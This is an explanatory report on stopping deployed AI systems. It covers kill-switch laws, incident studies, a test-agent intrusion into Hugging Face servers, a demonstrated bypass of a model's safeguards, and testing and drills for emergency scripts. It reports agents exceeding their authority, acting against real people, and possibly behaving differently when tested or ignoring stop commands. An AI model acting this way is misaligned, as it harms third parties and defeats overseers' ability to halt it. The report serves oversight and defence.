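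Using language models to code the incidents adds more uncertainty. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, and on whether a stop had been possible in about 60%. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.46 and 0.32, where 1 is perfect. Even when the models agreed, both could be wrong, since different models often make the same mistakes. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which they had agreed, mostly difficult ones, and changed five. No agreement figure exists for the split between missing authority and missing technology. That split also depends on his decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap, although reliable screening for them is not technically feasible.

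Perez considers the autonomy ratings the least reliable of his classifications. Of the 30 autonomous agents that people lacked the technology to stop, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and six were software agents. The study is therefore better evidence about robotaxis than about an agent that pays bills.

Wang and colleagues' study is closer to the case of the payment agent. They searched two incident databases, including the one Perez used, and kept 695 cases in which a deployed agent's dealings with people had gone wrong. They define agents broadly enough to include chatbots, and 242 of the cases involved a highly autonomous agent. Two researchers sorted the cases by hand into 12 types of failure.

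| Type of failure | All cases | Highly autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| People could not easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| People saw the failure but had no time to act | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could effectively repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

People saw the failure but had no time to act in 22% of the cases with highly autonomous agents and in about 1% of the others. Wang and colleagues caution that their counts describe published reports and do not show how common each failure is. The difference is large, though, and its cause is obvious. An agent that works through many steps without asking leaves people few chances to step in.

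In some cases, stopping the agent came too late or was not enough to undo its actions. An Australian telecommunications company's agent kept mistakenly sending technicians to jobs while staff tried to stop it, and stopping it would not have recalled those already on the road. Another agent, testing what it could do with a booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore the person's place. Wang and colleagues conclude that users need controls between letting an agent run and shutting it down. The design company Figma had no such control when it found one of its AI tools reproducing Apple's weather app, so it disabled the whole feature.

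### Halting an attack without knowing the attacker

The intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents shows how much a defender can stop on its own. It ran from July 9 to 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. The agents gained administrator rights over several groups of Hugging Face's servers in under 13 hours, according to Willison in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

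Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) that software using a language model to sort security alerts had connected the signs of a break-in. Staff closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines, cancelled the stolen credentials and informed the police. They still did not know which model was behind the attack. OpenAI asked that day whether Hugging Face had been affected by the attack it had just disclosed. On July 20, by Willison's account, OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised it was looking at the same incident.

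Hugging Face could shut the intruder out of its own machines without anyone's permission, and evidence of unauthorised access was enough to justify doing so. Shutting down the agents themselves would have required knowing whose they were, and then OpenAI or whoever ran their servers would have had to act. A defender can therefore act on much weaker evidence than someone who wants to switch off another company's system, but it can protect only itself.

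The owner of the agents can do more once it knows they are misbehaving. On July 28, AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people and organisations, and it contained the incident within about an hour. That hour does not include the time the agents ran before anyone noticed.

Hugging Face also found gaps in its preparations. Its first attempt to analyse the attack failed because safeguards in the commercial AI models it used blocked the attackers' commands. The safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an intruder, so this was in effect a false trip during an emergency. Hugging Face switched to a model on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 logged events in hours, rather than the days it would normally have needed. The intruders had also spread during a weekend, and the company has since changed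 its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day.

### Withdrawing two models

The US Commerce Department ordered the other stop on June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. It told the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, to that model and to Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that only selected organisations could use. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

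The Commerce Department relied on export controls, which govern what foreigners may receive. An executive order signed a week earlier had not created any power to halt a model. Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. If it had been able to block only some users, the department's order would have stopped far less use of the models.

The government's evidence was a demonstrated way to get past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a legal process "grounded in technical facts." Outsiders cannot judge who was right because the government has published neither the order nor any specific finding about national security.

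Anthropic then trained a new classifier to block the demonstrated method, and the government checked it. Access returned in stages from late June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on July 1. Perez points out that no statute required this sequence of steps.

### Stop buttons in law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to interrupt it through a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. High-risk systems include those used to select job applicants or assess borrowers, but probably not the payment agent. The provider must build in the means of stopping, and a company using the system must suspend its use if it has reason to think the system poses certain risks. The Act does not define a safe state, and no public authority may press the button, although regulators can order a system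 off the market.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament agreed to apply it from December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as lifts. Under that timetable, no company yet has a legal duty to provide a stop button.

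Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping a system. He considers Vietnam's law, in force since March, the clearest about who must act. Under that law, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system after a serious incident, and state agencies can order a suspension.

The United States has no AI law that lets the government halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the House of Representatives on July 23, would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off particular users and shut a system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such steps after certain defined incidents. A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and the Secretary would have to answer within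 five days, but the developer would have to obey in the meantime. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for ending it.

ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* describes rival bills. The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have a federal standards institute write standards and guidance for controlling agents. An AI Emergency Button Act was introduced in the House on September 24, eight days after the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a separate bill of the same name. None of these bills had become law when Perez completed his survey in early October.

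Lord Clement-Jones, a member of Britain's House of Lords, proposed adding a kill switch to a cyber security bill. According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, the government rejected the amendment, arguing that the country cannot simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from building or misusing them abroad.

The NCSC's interim advice of August 20, summarised by Infosecurity Magazine, is that organisations should be able to halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access and its connection to the model. The NCSC also recommends giving each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, and making a named person responsible for it. The advice is not binding, and the NCSC plans to replace it with formal guidance, but it covers more of the things that must be stopped than most of the laws do.

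### The damage a universal switch could do

A switch that turned off a widely used model would also stop everything that depends on it. In ITPro's article, Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns that many businesses' work could stop overnight, and that using a switch too readily or without clear standards could cause economic harm. A bill that the California legislature passed in 2024, but the governor vetoed, would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

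If 10,000 companies rely on a model and each loses $2,000 for every day without it, withdrawing the model costs them $20 million a day. The company with the faulty payment agent faces a loss of $480,000. It can prevent most of that by cancelling one key and calling the bank, at almost no cost to anyone else, so a switch that turns off the model for everyone is a very poor response to its problem.

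The TechRadar article, an opinion piece by an executive at the software company ThoughtSpot, argues for this kind of local control. It recommends that companies map which systems each agent can reach, so that they can cut off one agent without affecting the others. It also says that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented this year's incidents. That is probably true, but a stop is also meant to shorten incidents that have already begun. The article cites the EU's rules for general-purpose models as proof that European law contains no red button, but it overlooks Article 14.

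Cancelling one agent's key, or using any other local control, cannot deal with a fault in the model itself, such as a weakness in its safeguards that lets any user obtain dangerous help. The US government alleged this danger in June, and only Anthropic could act on it for every user. The best stop is the smallest one that covers the fault, so developers need to be able to disable one ability or cut off one group of users, as well as withdraw the whole model.

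Many companies lack even a local way to stop an agent. ITPro reports that 79% of the 459 security and compliance professionals surveyed by Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, said their organisation had no tested way to shut down a running agent in real time. Such a company may have to choose between letting a faulty agent continue and disconnecting a system it needs for other work. ITPro's interviewees advise companies to list the processes that depend on each model and prepare fallbacks for the most important ones, which would make any shutdown less damaging.

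### Before the agent starts again

Perez found no law in force that specifies who may put a halted agent back to work or on what evidence. He proposes that emergency orders give the authority's reasons, state the conditions for restarting and who certifies them, and expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that the order is necessary. A company can adopt similar rules for its own agents.

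Before restarting the payment agent, its owners would need to know why it paid bills twice, because the same fault would repeat the error. The new invoice format might be only part of the cause. They would then run the corrected agent on that morning's invoices without a connection to the bank. They would also compare the bank's records with their own, because the agent might otherwise repeat payments that it had made but not recorded.

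Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should check these results and approve the restart. The agent should get a new key and at first make only small payments at a slow pace, and each order should wait an hour before it reaches the bank. Staff can relax these limits after an error-free period that includes the busiest days of the month.

Anthropic's repair in June met a narrower test, since it blocked the method the government had pointed to but could not prove that no other method existed. Requiring that proof would probably have kept the models offline for good, so whoever sets the conditions has to decide beforehand how much evidence is enough.

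## Test the arrangement before trusting it

Running the repaired payment agent on old invoices is a replay, which takes the least effort of the four tests an organisation can run before relying on a script. The table applies the tests, in order, to the script that isolates a laptop when two out of three signs of ransomware appear.

| Test | For the laptop script | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
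| Replay | Run the script on last year's recorded activity, including known attacks | Whether today's data still look like last year's |
| Silent run | Let the script read live data and log what it would have done, while staff make their own decisions | What isolating a laptop does to people's work |
| Reversible action | Let it isolate ordinary office laptops, at most 20 an hour, which staff can release | How it copes with unusual or more important machines |
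| Wider limits | Add one group of machines at a time | How it copes with emergencies nobody has met yet |

Engineers should replay events they did not use to set the thresholds, because a script will do well on the cases they built it around.

### What a silent run can catch

Hospitals call a silent run a silent trial. *STEP* (2026), a paper on testing AI for pathology, describes it as running a frozen AI system on live patient data while clinicians cannot see its output.

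*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants' swollen kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. On past cases held back from training, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the team ran it silently on new patients from August to December 2020, the score fell to 0.50. The model called all 523 kidneys obstructed, although only 136 were, so counting only missed obstructions would not have revealed the failure.

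The main cause was a difference in file format, as the old images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team converted the new images to JPEGs before running the model, the score rose to about 0.85. After retraining, the model scored about 0.91 on 711 further kidneys. Even then, it wrongly flagged nearly half of the kidneys that did not need surgery, so it was better suited to prompting a closer look than to deciding whether to operate.

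A silent run also shows whether the script would have acted in time, if its log records when each action would have taken effect. But there is no standard way to run one. A review of silent trials in medicine found that methods varied hugely, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). An organisation should therefore write down its own pass mark before the run begins.

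### Agreement with people is weak evidence

The obvious measure is how often the script and the staff agree. Randall Degges of the software company Snyk told IT Brew that companies should log an AI's decisions and have a person check whether they would have made the same ones. He said people start to feel confident about removing the human as agreement nears 100%.

When emergencies are rare, the overall rate of agreement between the script and a human reviewer means little. If 2% of suspicious logins are real intrusions, a script that never acts agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. The company should calculate agreement separately for real intrusions and harmless logins.

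High agreement can be a bad sign. Suppose the script and the reviewer are each wrong about 5% of events. If their errors are independent, they agree on 90.5% of events, and every disagreement reveals a mistake by one of them. If they are always wrong about the same events, they always agree, and comparing them reveals none of the errors. This can happen when engineers trained the model on the reviewers' past decisions. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons had operated on it, so a model that copied a needless operation would have been marked correct.

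To limit automation bias, reviewers should also record their own decision before they see the script's. An even better test compares both decisions with what investigators later establish, such as whether the account's owner was the person logging in.

Events that both the script and the reviewer dismiss are the hardest to check because nobody normally investigates them. Suppose the script and the reviewer dismiss the same 9,800 logins, and investigators examine a random 300 and find no intrusions. Up to about 1% of the dismissed logins, or almost 100, could still be intrusions. Investigators should therefore also examine the dismissed logins that came closest to triggering the script.

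### Two years without a miss

Suppose the laptop script runs for two years without missing an attack or isolating anyone by mistake, and its owners want to extend it to servers. If no ransomware reached a laptop in that time, this record is good evidence that the script rarely isolates laptops by mistake, but no evidence of how often it would miss an attack. The record would be the same if somebody had accidentally disconnected the script on the first day. Even if the script had caught five out of five attacks, its true miss rate could be as high as 45%.

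If a script misses a share p of emergencies, the chance that it catches n independent emergencies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below p, testers need enough trials without a miss to bring that chance down to 5%. For p = 1%, this takes 299 trials. For small p the number is close to 3 ÷ p, so claiming a miss rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. Each miss during the trials raises the number needed.

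| Misses during the trials | Trials to claim a rate below 5% | Below 1% | Below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 | 299 | About 3,000 |
| One | 93 | 473 | About 4,700 |
| Two | 124 | 628 | About 6,300 |

Accepting less confidence reduces the number of trials needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing control software, requires 45 clean trials to support the 5% claim at 90% confidence. Many real tests use far fewer. *DUCTILE* (2026), which describes an AI agent for engineering analysis, cites the figure of 299 from the testing of aircraft materials but recommends at least ten repetitions of each task before deployment. Ten clean runs of a task are compatible with a 26% failure rate on that task, although testing hundreds of different tasks gives a better picture of the agent as a whole.

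Testers also have to count every miss. A script that misses 1% of emergencies has about a one in twenty chance of passing 299 trials in a row, so testers who started again after every miss would eventually get a clean run. Starting again is fair only after a repair, because the repair makes it a different script.

#### Whether the trials resemble emergencies

At five attacks a year, the company would need about 60 years to see 299 real ones, so it has to stage them. Engineers can run a harmless program that rewrites files as ransomware does. But running the same program 299 times on the same type of laptop is closer to one trial than to 299. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots, gives a similar warning about robot trials that share a set-up or an operator.

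Staged attacks may also be easier to catch than real ones. In the laptop script example, intruders disable the laptop's security program in 10% of attacks, and the script then misses them. If every staged attack left that program running, the script would catch about 298 out of 300 staged attacks and still miss more than one real attack in ten. Some of the staged attacks should therefore come from people who know how the script works and are trying to beat it. Their results should be counted separately, since they don't show how often ordinary attacks get through. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) warns that certificates based on an AI agent's clean record depend on assumptions that audits do not test.

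For an AI agent, testers may not know which failures to stage. A method that the mathematician I. J. Good published in 1953 can estimate the chance that the next test session will reveal a new kind of failure. If 200 sessions have revealed 12 kinds of failure, four of which occurred only once, that chance is about 4 ÷ 200, or 2%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, developed an upper limit for this chance that remains valid however often developers check it and whenever they stop testing. The basic version assumes that the test tasks are a random sample of real use. An extension allows the tasks to differ from real use, but only in a known way. The estimate does not measure how bad a new failure would be.

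#### After an update

Trials of an old version of a model are only indirect evidence about a new one. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies on safety, Google DeepMind reassesses a model's critical capabilities when a later version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance". An emergency script needs a stricter rule, because the kidney model failed because of a file format even though the model had not changed.

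The company can save its test cases and run both the old and new versions of the script on them. Suppose the versions give different results on ten of 300 cases, and the new version is the one that fails in nine of those. If the versions were equally good, a split that uneven would happen only about 2% of the time, so the update has probably made the script worse. The new version's pass rate alone is less informative. An agent that passes 45 of 50 trials could have a true pass rate from 79% to 96%, according to *AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on retesting AI agents after changes.

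### Drill the people too

Staff need testing as much as the script does, and they should not know when a drill is coming. For *Inhospital cardiac arrest* (2022), Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues simulated 36 unannounced cardiac arrests on Danish hospital wards. They put a manikin in a bed and called in a nurse or nurse assistant, who had to use the ward's own equipment.

The median time to recognise the arrest was 37 seconds. After recognition, it took 37 seconds to start chest compressions, 144 to call the cardiac arrest team and 221 to give the first electric shock. The first shock therefore came about 4.3 minutes after the start, though timing the drill from recognition would have given less than four. The slowest third of the teams took a median of 93 seconds to begin compressions, and the fastest third took 13. Six of the 12 slowest teams moved the bed first, compared with one of the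 12 fastest. In discussions afterwards, some staff said they had assumed a colleague had already called the team.

The wards may be slower than these times suggest. Stærk and colleagues cancelled another 30 drills, 12 of them because of acutely ill patients and seven because the ward was too stretched, so they mostly measured calmer days. A company that drills only when its security team has time will also measure mostly calmer days.

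Drills may also improve performance. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* reports on a children's cardiac unit that began regular cardiac arrest drills in 2015. Staff then gave adrenaline sooner in drills and in real arrests, and more children survived. Other changes in care could explain part of the improvement, and earlier studies of such programmes had mixed results.

For the laptop script, timing should start when the test program rewrites its first file and stop when the laptop is off the network. In some drills the script should fail to run, and in others it should isolate the wrong machine, to test whether anyone notices and overrides it.

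#### Drills for stopping an agent

Companies can test a stop command in the same way. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a stand-down drill, which checks that an agent told to stop has lost its access and is doing nothing. It also recommends testing agents together. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's supposedly separate agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, which tests of single agents could not have revealed.

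In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky proposes giving a test agent several harmless changes to make, with some actions queued, and withdrawing its permission halfway through. Someone then independently checks whether the queued actions and the agent's subtasks stopped and whether its credentials no longer work. For the payment agent, that would mean checking the bank's test records instead of the agent's own status screen.

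#### Working without the machine

Many emergency plans say staff will take over by hand if the AI fails or has to be switched off. This is only an assumption until staff have done it, and people who no longer do a task may have lost the skill. A better plan sets a target that a drill can test. For example, operators of a chemical unit might have to have it within its normal limits 30 minutes after someone switches off the AI, then keep it there by hand for three days. The company with the payment agent could have its staff pay suppliers by hand for a day each month and record their errors and delays. The fallback also fails if only two people can do the work and both are on holiday.

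### Exercises for losing control of an AI

In the most serious emergency, people could no longer restrain an AI system. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that AI developers decide in advance who raises the alarm and when, and practise the procedure regularly. They also warn that a model may behave differently in tests, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem. A drill in which the agent stops on command is therefore weak evidence about an agent that resists, so some drills should assume that the agent ignores the command.

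RAND later ran exercises of this kind with groups of 15 to 20 senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how the officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a state-backed AI model for cyberattacks. Without agreed triggers, they spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis instead of responding to it. Halfway through, a rival model appeared that anyone could download, and the officials lost their influence over the first model's developer. The exercises identified gaps in planning, but they can't show how long a real response would take because nobody had to operate real systems.

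There is little public evidence of live drills at AI companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025) covers eight companies, one of which reported holding a full live emergency drill in the previous 12 months. That company also said it could return a model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, which is slow for an emergency that unfolds in minutes. Other companies may have held drills without disclosing them.

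### Widening and withdrawing authority

After every real event and every drill, the company should record when the first sign appeared, when the script and the staff acted, when each action took effect, and what investigators later found. It can then count misses, false trips and late responses. It should also sort overrides into those that stopped a wrong action and those that stopped a correct one. Someone other than the person who made the override should judge it, based on both the outcome and the information available at the time.

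These counts call for different changes.

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Enough varied trials with few errors, and staff reversed every wrong action in time | Add one group of machines |
| Staff are often late | Give the script more authority, starting with a hold |
| Too many false trips, or many overrides that helped | Reduce the script to a hold or an alert until engineers fix the cause |
| Too many misses | Keep the script and add another signal or a person watching |
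| Many overrides that harmed | Require staff to check a stated condition before cancelling |
| A new model version or a change in its data | Return to a silent run |
| The script exceeded its limits, or staff could not undo its action | Withdraw its authority at once |

A script that misses 20% of attacks still stops the other 80%, so switching it off helps only if its replacement stops more. The danger is that staff will rely on it too much, so they need to know its miss rate.

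The company should decide beforehand how many misses are too many. Suppose it accepted the laptop script on the assumption that the script misses 5% of attacks. Under that assumption, 20 attacks would produce one miss on average, and four or more misses less than 2% of the time. After a fourth miss, the company should drop the assumption and compare the expected losses again. Even one miss deserves an investigation, because its cause may affect every machine.

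The person on call should be able to narrow the script's authority quickly and alone. Before widening it, the company should require new trials on the machines concerned and approval from someone who did not write the script. A clean record on office laptops is weak evidence that the script will work well on servers, where a backup program may rewrite thousands of files every night.
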